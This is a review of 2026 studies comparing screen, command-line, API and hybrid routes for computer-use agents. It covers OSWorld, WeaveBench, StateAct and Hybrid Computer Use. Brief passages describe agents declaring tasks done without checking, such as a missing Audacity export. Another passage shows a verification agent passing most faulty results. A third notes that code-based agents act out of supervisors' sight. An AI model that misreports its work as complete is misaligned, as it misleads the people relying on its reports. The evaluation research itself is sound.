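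The agents worked on a Linux desktop in OpenClaw, an open-source harness with terminal, file, code and browser tools. Li and colleagues added a screenshot tool and nine basic actions, such as clicking, dragging and typing. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, graded each run. It split the required outputs into specific conditions, checked them against files, screenshots and the record of the agent's actions, and scored the run from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions. The final score is the average of the eight or the score for correct outputs, whichever is lower, so good scores for effort or style can't make up for a wrong result. Fabricated evidence reduces the score to zero. A run passes if it scores at least 0.8.

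Li and colleagues ran four models three times, once with only the screen tools, once with only the command-line tools and once with both:

| Tools available | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Commands only | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 35.1% | 33.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Opus 4.7 completed about 2 tasks with the screen alone, 4 with commands alone and 40 with both. The difference is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work needs both routes, because the benchmark's designers left out tasks that one route could handle. On two other benchmarks that let agents use both, OSWorld-MCP and MCPWorld, adding a route raised the success rate by only three to five percentage points.

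Li and colleagues attribute the screen-only failures to screenshots that filled the model's context before the task ended. This is a problem of too many steps and doesn't show that the GUI lacked the necessary functions. A harness that discarded old screenshots might have done better.

The way the tasks are written also accounts for some of the need for both code and the graphical interface. The tasks generally ask for a structured data file, which Li and colleagues count as work for code, and a screenshot as evidence. In 11 tasks, these requirements are the only reason the agent needs both routes. Another 103 tasks include at least one further operation from the table, but it may need only one of the routes. Under this classification, only 50 tasks (44%) are certain to have a further reason for using each route. In the others, the agent may need the screen only to take the screenshot.

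These were mid-2026 models in one harness, and the scores have risen since. In October, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 averaged 53.25% with an interface that adds the accessibility tree, up from 46.5% in the original test. They also used a different harness, so the tree may explain only part of the improvement. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the pass rates in the table.

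### A short audit

Someone preparing to give an agent a program can look for these gaps in an hour or two, on a copy of the data:

1. List what the job needs. Include each operation, each fact that the agent must know and the evidence that would show that the job worked.
2. Find each item on the screen, logged in with the account that the agent will use. If an operation has no control, look for it in the documentation of the API or the command line.
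3. Test for hidden differences. Make two copies that differ only in something important, such as a formula and a typed number, and see whether any action on the screen tells them apart.
4. Compare the accessibility tree with the screen. Look for missing or unnamed elements, scroll through a long list and compare again. Then have the agent click the smallest controls.
5. Count the actions for one record and multiply by the number of records.
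6. Look for the opposite gap. For each step that the agent will do with code, ask what a person would notice by looking at the result, and whether anyone might have the file open.

For an invented accounting program that must send 40 payment reminders, the results might look like this:

| What the job needs | What the audit finds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Find the overdue invoices | The tree contains only the 25 rows on the screen | The agent must scroll or export the list |
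| Send 40 reminders | Each one takes five actions | 200 actions, possible but slow |
| Leave out customers with a payment plan | Only the API can filter by payment plan | No control |
| Confirm that the reminders arrived | The screen shows "Sent", and only the mail log records rejections | State that the program never draws |
| Check the letter's layout | The API returns the text without the layout | Only the screen shows it |

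An update to the program can open or close any of these gaps, so the audit is worth repeating after a major release.

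## How the routes compare on the same tasks

In 2026, several teams gave agents the same tasks and checks but varied the route the agents used, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, the best screen agent's completion rate was 11 percentage points higher than the best command-line agent's. In another, an agent that couldn't see the screen did as well as one that could. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the programmatic agents could use, which ranged from a fixed list of commands to an unrestricted shell or a full API.

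### The screen against a fixed list of commands

Zhou and colleagues assembled 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including office software, an audio editor and a 3D design program. They started from tasks written for screen agents and kept the programs that had commands in CLI-Anything, which generates command-line tools from source code. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result and removed tasks that made sense for only one route.

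The screen agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and could not open a terminal or a scripting console. The command-line agents had a shell, but could use it only to inspect files and to run CLI-Anything's commands or others that its skills recommended. If no command could do the job, the agent had to declare the task infeasible instead of editing the file directly. These limits were instructions in the prompt, so the experiment relied on the agents to obey them.

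To pass a task, an agent had to satisfy every check. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. These are different models, and GPT-5.5 is the newer one, so the 11-point gap probably understates the effect of the route. Three models attempted the tasks both ways:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command line | Time by screen | Time by command line |
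|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

With the commands, each model took less time but scored about half as high or less. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so the scores depended on the model as well as the commands.

Two tasks show what each route made easy. In the first, the agent had to create a four-page diagram in the diagram editor draw.io, with named pages, labelled shapes and connectors. Every command-line agent succeeded, because CLI-Anything had commands for adding pages, shapes and connectors. The screen agents all failed because they had to place and label each shape by hand, and they reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing. The checks concern the diagram's structure, such as which pages exist and what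 connects to what, although the task looks visual.

In the second, the agent had to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. Every screen agent succeeded by using the program's menus. Every command-line agent failed, because the commands didn't reliably save a label track in the project file. Many failed runs left the recording intact but added no labels.

Nearly all the command-line failures came from missing or faulty commands, but the screen agents failed for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 screen failures by GPT-5.4. In 61.3% of them, the agent got the sequence of steps wrong or left it incomplete, and in 38.7% it couldn't find the right control. In one Audacity task, the agent created three labels correctly, went through an export dialog and declared the job done without checking for the exported file, which didn't exist.

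Not knowing the steps apparently caused few of the agent's failures. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 explicit directions for 176 tasks, including menu paths and the order of actions. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. The agent still had to find each control and keep track of where it was.

### How much better commands would help

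To find out how much the gaps in the commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare CLI-Anything's code with the programs that score the tasks. The commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. Agents could still pass a larger share of the tasks, because some checks are used more than others and because the count excludes checks that the commands satisfy only in some cases.

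GPT-5.5 then repaired the commands until they could satisfy every check, and attempted the tasks again. Its pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The table compares some of the categories, with GPT-5.4's screen scores for reference:

| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
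| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what more complete commands could have done for this agent. GPT-5.5 had access to the scoring code while it repaired the commands, and it tested its repairs against the same checks that later scored the agent. Someone writing commands for ordinary use doesn't have those checks, so their commands would probably have more gaps. A stronger model might make better use of the same commands, so the figure is not a limit on command-line agents in general.

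Even with complete commands, GPT-5.5 failed 31% of the tasks, because it still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly. Its web score didn't change. Its spreadsheet and document scores fell by only two or three tasks each, so those drops may be chance.

### The screen against a free shell

The result looks quite different when the programmatic agent can use a shell freely. Li and colleagues, who built WeaveBench, also reran the short desktop tasks of the original OSWorld with GPT-5.5. One agent had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other never saw the screen but could run any command, write code and control the browser through an automation interface. Both agents had the same model, tasks and starting states, and their prompts differed only in how they described the tools.

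The shell agent completed 79.1% of the tasks and the screen agent 77.3%. OSWorld has roughly 360 tasks that don't need special login details, so the gap is six or seven tasks, small enough to be chance. The shell agent needed about half as many turns per task, 14.3 compared with 29.0, although turns in the two harnesses aren't exactly equivalent.

| Application | Shell | Screen | Turns by shell | Turns by screen |
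|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 82.6% | 72.7% | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% | 6.6 | 10.6 |
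| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |

Surprisingly, the shell agent's largest lead was in image editing. But most of the applications have few tasks. Judging by the percentages, the shell agent probably completed 15 of the 26 GIMP tasks, and the other agent 11. In Thunderbird, both agents probably completed 11 tasks, and their percentages differ because one has 15 scored runs and the other 14.

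The scoring could have favoured the shell. OSWorld's own checks often test for the particular state that someone using the GUI would leave behind. Li and colleagues replaced them with a judge, also running GPT-5.5, that could inspect the machine and the record of the agent's actions. The judge passed any agent that had achieved what the person wanted, whatever route it took. Screen agents have less to gain from this rule because they usually leave the state that the original checks test for. In LibreOffice and multi-application tasks, the judge credited successes that the original checks had missed because the agent had worked through files or the browser's automation interface.

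Some OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss a screen agent's report if it appears only on screen, which again favours the shell.

The judge was strict in other ways. It failed a run unless it found evidence of success, and it rejected some image edits that the original checks had accepted although the picture hadn't changed. People also reviewed its decisions. The screen agent's 77.3% is close to the scores above 78% that Li and colleagues cite for leading models on OSWorld-Verified, so the new scoring probably didn't lower its score much. Whether the shell agent deserved the extra credit depends on what the user wants. A corrected file may be all they need, but a user who is watching the program expects the open window to change too.

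*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used fixed checks instead of a judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, but this comparison excluded programs that didn't suit a command line, which left 343 tasks in 14 programs. The command-line agent could use CLI-Anything's commands, any shell command and Python.

| Route | Model | Tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
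| Screen | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Screen | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Command line | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 s |

With the same model, the screen agent completed about 20 more tasks and took more than four times as long. The difference in completed tasks is small enough that chance could explain some of it. OpenComputer's harness also tries to save the document after the agent stops, which helps a screen agent that did not save its work.

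### Phone tasks without the phone's screen

Android phones have a command line too, which developers reach through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only this access. The best coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 69.3% for the best screen agent that the researchers ran themselves.

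The agents that Gu and colleagues compare differed in model as well as route, though the paper presents the route as the main difference. The shell agents mostly ran large commercial models, while the screen agents ran open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the scores don't show how much of any difference is due to the route rather than the model.

Their estimate of what a shell can do at all is more useful. Working with a language model, they looked for a sequence of shell commands that would pass each task. They found one for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and for 101 of 117 in a harder benchmark, MobileWorld. Most of the remaining tasks involved pictures or sound, such as reading a receipt in a photo, drawing freehand or making a recording. A few needed values shown only on the app's screen, such as the total in a shopping cart.

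Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 kinds of task to suit the command line, such as deleting every file of one type or listing the three largest categories of spending. The shell agents completed 61% to 69% of these and the screen agents 22% to 33%. Some of the tasks can also be done on screen. For example, Android's settings list which apps may use the phone's location. Because the tasks were chosen to suit the command line, the gap can't show which route is better in general. But people do make such requests, and benchmarks built around screens mostly leave them out.

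### Business software with a full API

Web-based business software usually has an extensive API, and an agent with a terminal can call all of it. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 729 tasks in ServiceNow (used for IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (orders, invoices and stock). They work at ServiceNow, which makes the first of these products.

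They compared three main kinds of agent. The first had the tools of a freely available MCP server for each platform. The second used a browser and could read the accessibility tree, take screenshots and run JavaScript in the page, so it had more than the screen. The third had a terminal and could send any request to the platform's API. With two of the models, they later added an agent with a single tool, which could also send any API request but came without a terminal or files. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task:

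| Model | MCP server's tools | Browser | Terminal | One general API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

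For three of the four models, the terminal and the browser were about equally successful. The terminal's main advantage was cost, since the browser was two to eight times as expensive.

The MCP agents did badly because their tools covered too little. ServiceNow's server had 83 tools, but none for ordering from the catalog, reading a dashboard chart or several other operations, which made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. ERPNext's server had only seven tools, but these could create, read or update any type of record, and agents did far better with them. On the 444 tasks possible by every route, the MCP agents' success rates rose to between 52% and 60%, still well below the other agents' rates. Some tools set only a few of the fields that the API accepts, so an agent could create a record but not fill it in as the task required.

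With Sonnet, the single API tool raised the success rate from 32.9% to 73.5% and cut the cost by more than two-thirds. It worked much like an MCP tool, so tool calls themselves were not the problem.

Agents with similar average scores can succeed on different tasks. On ServiceNow, Sonnet's terminal agent completed 55 tasks that its browser agent failed, and the browser agent completed 51 that the terminal agent failed. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but others had a clear cause. The terminal agent failed all ten tasks that asked an administrator to act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. It found what seemed to be the right API operation and the server reported success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies in the browser session.

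The browser agent did no better than the terminal agent on the 40 tasks that required a number from a dashboard chart, even though it could read the chart directly and the terminal agent had to find the underlying records and redo the calculation.

Most of the 729 tasks need only a few API calls on one platform, so the results may not hold for longer jobs. But the choice of tasks probably didn't favour the terminal, because the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks come from benchmarks designed for browser agents.

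### How the browser caught up

One of those benchmarks is WebArena, which uses working copies of websites. In 2024, *Beyond Browsing* reported that an agent with access to the sites' APIs completed 29.2% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 14.8% for an agent that browsed using the accessibility tree. The API agent did better on sites with good APIs. GitLab's API had 988 documented operations, while the Reddit copy's had 31, with no documentation. The researchers had to write some of the missing operations.

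In one task, the agents had to find how many changes a certain person had made to a project on GitLab. The browsing agent scrolled through the project's long history until it ran out of steps, then answered zero. The API agent got the answer with three lines of Python.

By 2026 the order had reversed on GitLab. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, which adapted WebArena's GitLab tasks, browser agents completed 81% to 85% of the tasks and terminal agents 71% to 80%, with the browser agent ahead for every model. GitLab still had a good API, so the most likely explanation is that models had become much better at using web pages. An API's accuracy advantage can therefore disappear as models improve, even if the API remains cheaper to use.

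### Why the results seem to conflict

"Command-line agent" meant something different in almost every experiment. Zhou and colleagues limited agents to a list of commands that had many gaps. Wei and colleagues added an unrestricted shell and Python to a similar list, while Li and colleagues gave their agent an unrestricted shell from the start. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent had the whole API of a platform built to be used through its API.

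Agents that could do more compared better with a screen agent running the same model. Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower with only CLI-Anything's commands than it did through the screen, and 6 points lower when it could also use the shell and Python. Both task sets came from OpenComputer, but they were not identical. Bechard and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they kept the tasks and the model the same. Replacing a list of narrow tools with one general tool more than doubled the success rate.

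Zhou and colleagues' restriction is still reasonable. An agent with an unrestricted shell can skip the program and edit its files directly, so its score partly measures how well it writes code. With the restriction, the experiment mostly tests the commands themselves. Those results are the better guide for a company that will let an agent use only an approved list of tools. The other experiments are more relevant to someone whose agent has a terminal and permission to use it.

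### How far to trust the scores

Rigid checks can favour one route over another. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to add a sphere to a FreeCAD model and label it "Planet". The command-line agent did so but failed every check on the sphere, because the checks looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere". FreeCAD's GUI assigns that name automatically, but it was not in the instruction. Li and colleagues' judge might well have passed the same file. At most 5 of the 80 command-line failures that Zhou and colleagues sampled were of this kind, so accepting all such failures would raise GPT-5.5's score of 48.2% by only about three points.

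Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for such errors in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the check rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, concerned the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Of the 57 OSWorld failures, eight were valid solutions that the checks hadn't allowed for.

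At that rate, an agent that correctly completes 80% of OSWorld's tasks would score about 77% on the benchmark's own checks. This three-point error is larger than the gap between the shell and the screen in Li and colleagues' rerun. Because OSWorld's designers had screen agents in mind, its checks are also more likely to wrongly reject unexpected solutions from a shell, which would bias the comparison against the shell.

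Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they can't tell how many passes were undeserved. Their judgments also varied. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, one group considered 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%.

Replacing fixed checks with a model's judgment can make scores less accurate. Wei and colleagues compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 runs. Their fixed checks matched the human verdicts on 113 runs, while a model judge that worked from screenshots and the record of actions matched them on 95. The judge missed small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. Li and colleagues' judge could open the files, so it was less likely to miss such errors.

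Most of these checks also don't test for damage elsewhere. Bechard and colleagues' checks confirm that the requested change exists, but not that the agent changed nothing else. They separately examined the agents' requests to the platforms and found that unintended changes were rare by either route. They didn't measure how serious those changes were.

The table summarizes the comparisons. The gap is the programmatic agent's success rate minus the screen or browser agent's, in percentage points.

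| Study | What the programmatic agent could use | What the other agent could use | Gap | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | CLI-Anything's commands | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | −24 to −35 | The cost of relying on an incomplete list of commands |
| Wei and colleagues | Similar commands, a shell and Python | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | −6 | The trade between speed and accuracy on desktop tasks that suit a command line |
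| Li and colleagues | A free shell, code and browser automation | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | +2 | Whether short desktop tasks need the screen when only the outcome counts |
| Gu and colleagues | Android's command line | The phone's screen | Unclear, because the models differed | Which phone tasks a shell can do at all |
| Bechard and colleagues | A ready-made MCP server | A browser, including the accessibility tree | −32 to −41 | The cost of narrow tools |
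| Bechard and colleagues | A terminal and the full API | The same browser | −1 to +9 | Cost and accuracy on short tasks in software with a good API |
| *Beyond Browsing* | The sites' APIs and Python | A browser, through the accessibility tree | +14 | How far browsing lagged behind APIs in 2024 |

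## Choosing, combining and switching routes

Most of the experiments so far gave an agent one route for a whole task. In ordinary use, an agent can often choose a route at each step, and the best route for finding records may be a poor one for changing them.

### A procedure for each part of a job

Take the invented accounting program and its 40 payment reminders again. The agent must find the overdue invoices, leave out customers with a payment plan, send the reminders and confirm that they arrived. For each part of the job, it can work through these steps:

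1. Find where the program keeps the information. The invoices and payment plans are in the program's database, and the record of rejected emails is in the mail server's log.
2. Look for a supported way to read or change it, such as an API operation, an MCP tool or a command. Here the API can filter invoices by payment plan. Try the operation on one record before running it on 40.
3. Use the screen if the result is visual or if nothing else reaches it. The agent opens one letter to check its layout. If the API has no operation for sending, the agent also presses Send on the screen.
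4. Switch routes when the current one stops producing new evidence. If the screen doesn't show whether an email went out, pressing Send again may send it twice, so the agent should read the mail log.
5. Check the result where it has to take effect. For the reminders, this again means the mail log, since the program displays "Sent" too early.

The main reason to try programmatic access before the graphical interface is that it usually costs less. Accuracy is a weaker reason, because browser agents did about as well as terminal agents in most of Bechard and colleagues' tests.

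Agents often fail to switch. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes an agent that had to collect evidence about network traffic in Wireshark. The agent recognized that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps, and scored 0.59 out of 1. A second run with the same model divided the work among three roles. A manager without access to the computer defined one subtask at a time and gave it to a screen agent or a command-line agent, which started with a fresh context. An auditor with read-only access then inspected the result. The manager recorded that the dialog had failed and which evidence was still missing, so later agents went straight to collecting that evidence, and the run scored 0.92.

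With this arrangement, Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 80.7% of WeaveBench's tasks, up from 51.8%, but used 2.3 times as many tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, its binary score rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, with 3.6 times as many output tokens. The OSWorld comparison is less controlled because the baseline agent worked through the screen one action at a time, while the new one could also use a command line directly.

Models also differ in how readily they switch. Wang and colleagues looked at what four models did after a failed call to a screen or accessibility tool. GPT-5.4 made its next call through a different route 37% of the time, Grok 4.7 33% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 25%. Claude Opus 5.5 switched after one of 55 errors. Retrying the same route is often right, for example when the call contained a typo. But someone who wants an agent to change route after two or three failures should probably write that rule into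 its instructions.

### The criteria from 2025

Zhang and colleagues offered an earlier set of criteria, based on how the two kinds of agent work rather than on experiments. Their recommendations hold up fairly well against later results:

| Situation | Recommendation in 2025 | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| The API is stable and well documented | API | Still sound, mainly because of cost |
| Speed is critical | API | Still sound |
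| The agent's access must be limited | API | True of a short list of operations, but not of an unrestricted shell |
| The software is old or closed | Screen | Still sound, unless someone can build an interface |
| Someone must check the appearance or test the interface | Screen | Still sound |
| The work is graphical, such as drawing or animation | Screen | Too broad |
| The API covers only part of the job | Both | Still sound |
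| The API may grow later | Both | Still sound |

An agent can often make a graphical change with code and use the screen to check whether it looks right. The advice on graphical work does not separate these two steps. Li and colleagues' shell agent completed more image-editing tasks than their screen agent, and Zhou and colleagues' best command-line agent passed more 3D design tasks than their best screen agent.

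Zhang and colleagues mostly choose a kind of agent for a whole project, whereas the procedure above is for choosing a route for each part of a job. But they also describe software that combines APIs and graphical interfaces, such as a bank's system that checks a loan applicant's credit score through an API and then updates the customer's record through a web page, because the customer database has no suitable API.

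Using the screen also makes an agent easier to supervise, regardless of what it can reach by other routes. A person can watch a screen agent's clicks and step in, while API calls happen out of sight. An agent that works in code therefore needs to show a preview or keep a readable log if someone will supervise it.

### StateAct: code first, with a subagent for the screen

Harnesses that combine routes were already appearing in 2025. Wang and colleagues describe CoAct-1, in which a coordinating agent passed each subtask to a programmer agent or a screen agent, and UFO2, which combined screen control and accessibility data with applications' own APIs.

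StateAct, which Yang and colleagues built at Salesforce, operates software through code by default. Its main agent has a shell, Python and a file editor, but no mouse or keyboard. To find an application's data, the agent first uses the model's existing knowledge of mail folders, browser profiles and document formats, then searches the disk if the location is still uncertain.

For other work, the main agent calls a subagent. One subagent handles web pages by reading their structure as text, running JavaScript and clicking elements identified in the page's code. The GUI subagent works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The main agent should call it only after searching for a file, database or page structure and finding none, or when the effect exists only on the screen. In one task, the main agent wrote events directly into a calendar file and used the GUI subagent only to confirm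 that they appeared in the calendar program.

On OSWorld 2.0, the main agent called the GUI subagent in 28 of 108 tasks. These calls made up 1.1% of its steps, but each call can start a run of up to 50 turns. The share is about 11% if those turns are included. Neither figure includes work on web pages.

StateAct also has ways to keep long jobs on track. Each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns a short report, so its screenshots don't fill the main agent's context. The harness summarizes older history when context space runs low, and it shows the main agent a checklist of the task on every turn.

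With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model in OSWorld 2.0's screen-based harness. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. Chance could explain the gain of about seven completed tasks, but the difference in cost is too large to be due to chance.

Most of the $64 saving must have come from input, such as screenshots and history that the model rereads on each turn. Output fell from 224,000 to 100,000 tokens per task. StateAct's 100,000 output tokens can't have cost more than its $7.80 total, so the other 124,000 would have cost less than $10 at the same price.

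Yang and colleagues also removed parts of StateAct to see how much each one helped:

| Version, all with Claude Opus 4.8 | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0's screen-based harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without its final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct without summaries and checklist | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| StateAct with the screen controls in the main agent and no GUI subagent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
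| A shell alone | 15.7% | 45.9% |

The shell alone did worse than the screen-based harness, so replacing the screen with a command line isn't enough for these long tasks. But the shell-only version also had no subagents or final check, so we can't tell from this result how much of the loss came from the missing screen.

The result for the version with screen controls in the main agent is more surprising, because this version had an additional way to act but scored about ten points lower than the full system on the partial measure. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent should work on program state first. It could also mean that keeping screenshots in a separate context helps, since the main agent apparently still had its code tools in this test.

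StateAct improved scores less with a weaker model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the binary score rose from 8.3% to 11.1%, a gain of three tasks, and the partial score rose only from 41.5% to 42.0%.

The choice of model for the GUI subagent mattered too. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude with their own smaller, 31-billion-parameter model. Partial scores hardly changed on four shorter benchmarks, but on OSWorld 2.0 the score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%. For 28 tasks to account for the whole loss, their average score would have had to fall by 71 points, so the weaker subagent probably hurt results in other tasks as well, perhaps because the main agent called it more often when it failed. The savings from a cheaper screen model may therefore not be worth the lost performance on long tasks, even if the agent seldom uses the screen.

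### A final check that passed most faulty work

When StateAct's main agent marks a task as finished, the harness starts a separate agent to check the work. The checker receives the original instruction and can read files, run commands and query web pages, but it can't edit anything. It doesn't see the main agent's history or its reasons for marking the task as finished. It must find the actual file or database that the instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the main agent created. If the checker finds a fault, the harness returns the work to the main agent, up to three times.

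This catches some errors that would not show up in a screenshot or a progress report. In one type of failure, an agent is asked to import 14 events into a calendar, and the downloaded copy contains all 14 but the calendar's own storage contains only 8. In another task, the checker worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the source documents and found that the main agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The main agent then found a newer email and corrected the status.

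The checker still let most faulty work through. Of the 76 imperfect results it examined, it passed 68 and rejected 8. It also wrongly rejected one of the 29 fully correct results. The totals make the weakness clear:

- Of the 96 results it passed, 28 were fully correct, or 29%.
- Of all 108 tasks, 29 ended with a fully correct result, or 27%.

A pass is therefore almost no evidence that a task is complete. Rejections are much more reliable, since eight of the nine were correct.

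Yang and colleagues explain that the checker mostly detects structural faults, such as a missing file, the wrong format or a result saved in the wrong place. It is much worse at finding wrong values because it reads the same sources as the main agent and tends to interpret them the same way. It therefore reaches the same wrong answer and treats the match as confirmation. Only 14 of the 68 misses were faults that a structural check could have caught.

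The check was probably still worth having, since the partial score was about four points lower without it. It sent 28 tasks back for more work, and six of them ended as full successes. To catch wrong values, however, the check needs information the agent didn't produce, such as a known total, a second source or the judgment of someone who knows the business.

### Hybrid Computer Use: three channels for one agent

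StateAct fixes in advance which agent may use the screen. The Hybrid Computer Use interface, which Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research released in October 2026, lets one model choose among three channels. The programmatic channel consists of the model's usual shell, code and file tools. The semantic channel is a tool that works through accessibility data, and the visual channel is a tool that takes screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard input. The interface adds no planner or subagents, so it works with existing harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code.

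Most of the new design is in the accessibility tool. The model can send several actions in one call and put waits between them. In a simplified, invented example, it might set up a recurring meeting like this:

```
press  r12  checkbox "Repeat weekly"
wait   r12  is checked
type   r15  text box "Number of weeks"  "6"
press  r20  button "Save"
wait   text "Event saved" appears
```

A wait holds the batch, without sending any input, until the expected state appears, so the agent doesn't have to stop to check the state after every action. If an action fails or a wait times out, the batch stops and the tool reports how far it got. The agent can then continue without repeating actions that have already run.

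The tool returns a report of what changed:

```
r12    unchecked -> checked
r15    "" -> "6"
new    text "Event saved"
```

With this report, the agent often doesn't need to look at the screen again. The report also distinguishes an action that certainly never reached the program from one that may have had an effect. The agent can safely repeat an action that never arrived, but if the effect is unknown, it should first check whether the change happened.

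An agent that switches channels can easily act on old information. For example, if it takes a screenshot, opens a dialog box through the accessibility tool and then clicks a point from the screenshot, the dialog may cover that point. Before each click based on a screenshot, the interface compares the current windows, their order and the active window with those in the last screenshot. If they have changed, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. A similar check blocks accessibility actions if the original element is gone.

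Wang and colleagues compared their interface, Hybrid Computer Use, with CUA Driver, an open-source tool that also offers all three channels. With GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, the partial score was 72.4% with Hybrid Computer Use and 68.8% with CUA Driver. The binary scores were 32.4% and 31.5%, a difference of one task. Both cost about $10 per task, but Hybrid Computer Use needed 78 tool calls on average instead of 112 and finished in 38 minutes instead of 48.

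With Claude Opus 5, Hybrid Computer Use scored about four points above the model's official leaderboard result on both measures and cost 20% less. Claude's binary score of 35.2% was the highest among the full-benchmark results that Wang and colleagues compared, using leaderboard data from September 22, 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the highest partial score, at 72.4%.

### What happened without the screen

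Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their interface on 361 short tasks from the original OSWorld, with GPT-5.4. They ran each version three times:

| Version | Average score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| All three channels | 65.6% | 28.6 |
| No screenshots or mouse and keyboard input | 66.1% | 32.2 |
| No accessibility tool | 62.8% | 33.3 |
| No skill explaining the interface | 64.0% | 33.5 |
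| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 |

Removing screenshots made no clear difference to the agent's score. Without them, it did slightly worse in two runs and better in the third, though it always needed more steps. But it could still read the program's on-screen elements and press its buttons through the accessibility tool. The result therefore shows that the agent could do these short tasks without screenshots, but not that it could do them without the GUI.

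The skill mainly prevented mistakes in using the tools. The interface rejected 17.4% of accessibility and screen calls for malformed arguments without the skill, and 1.4% with it. An agent given a new interface should therefore also get instructions and examples, since the tool definitions alone may not be enough.

### Models divide the work differently

Given the same three channels, four models used them in quite different proportions. The table shows how many of their calls to the two desktop tools went through accessibility data, and how much each model gained over CUA Driver on the short OSWorld tasks:

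| Model | Share through accessibility data | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 3.3 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 68% | 6.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 2.9 points |

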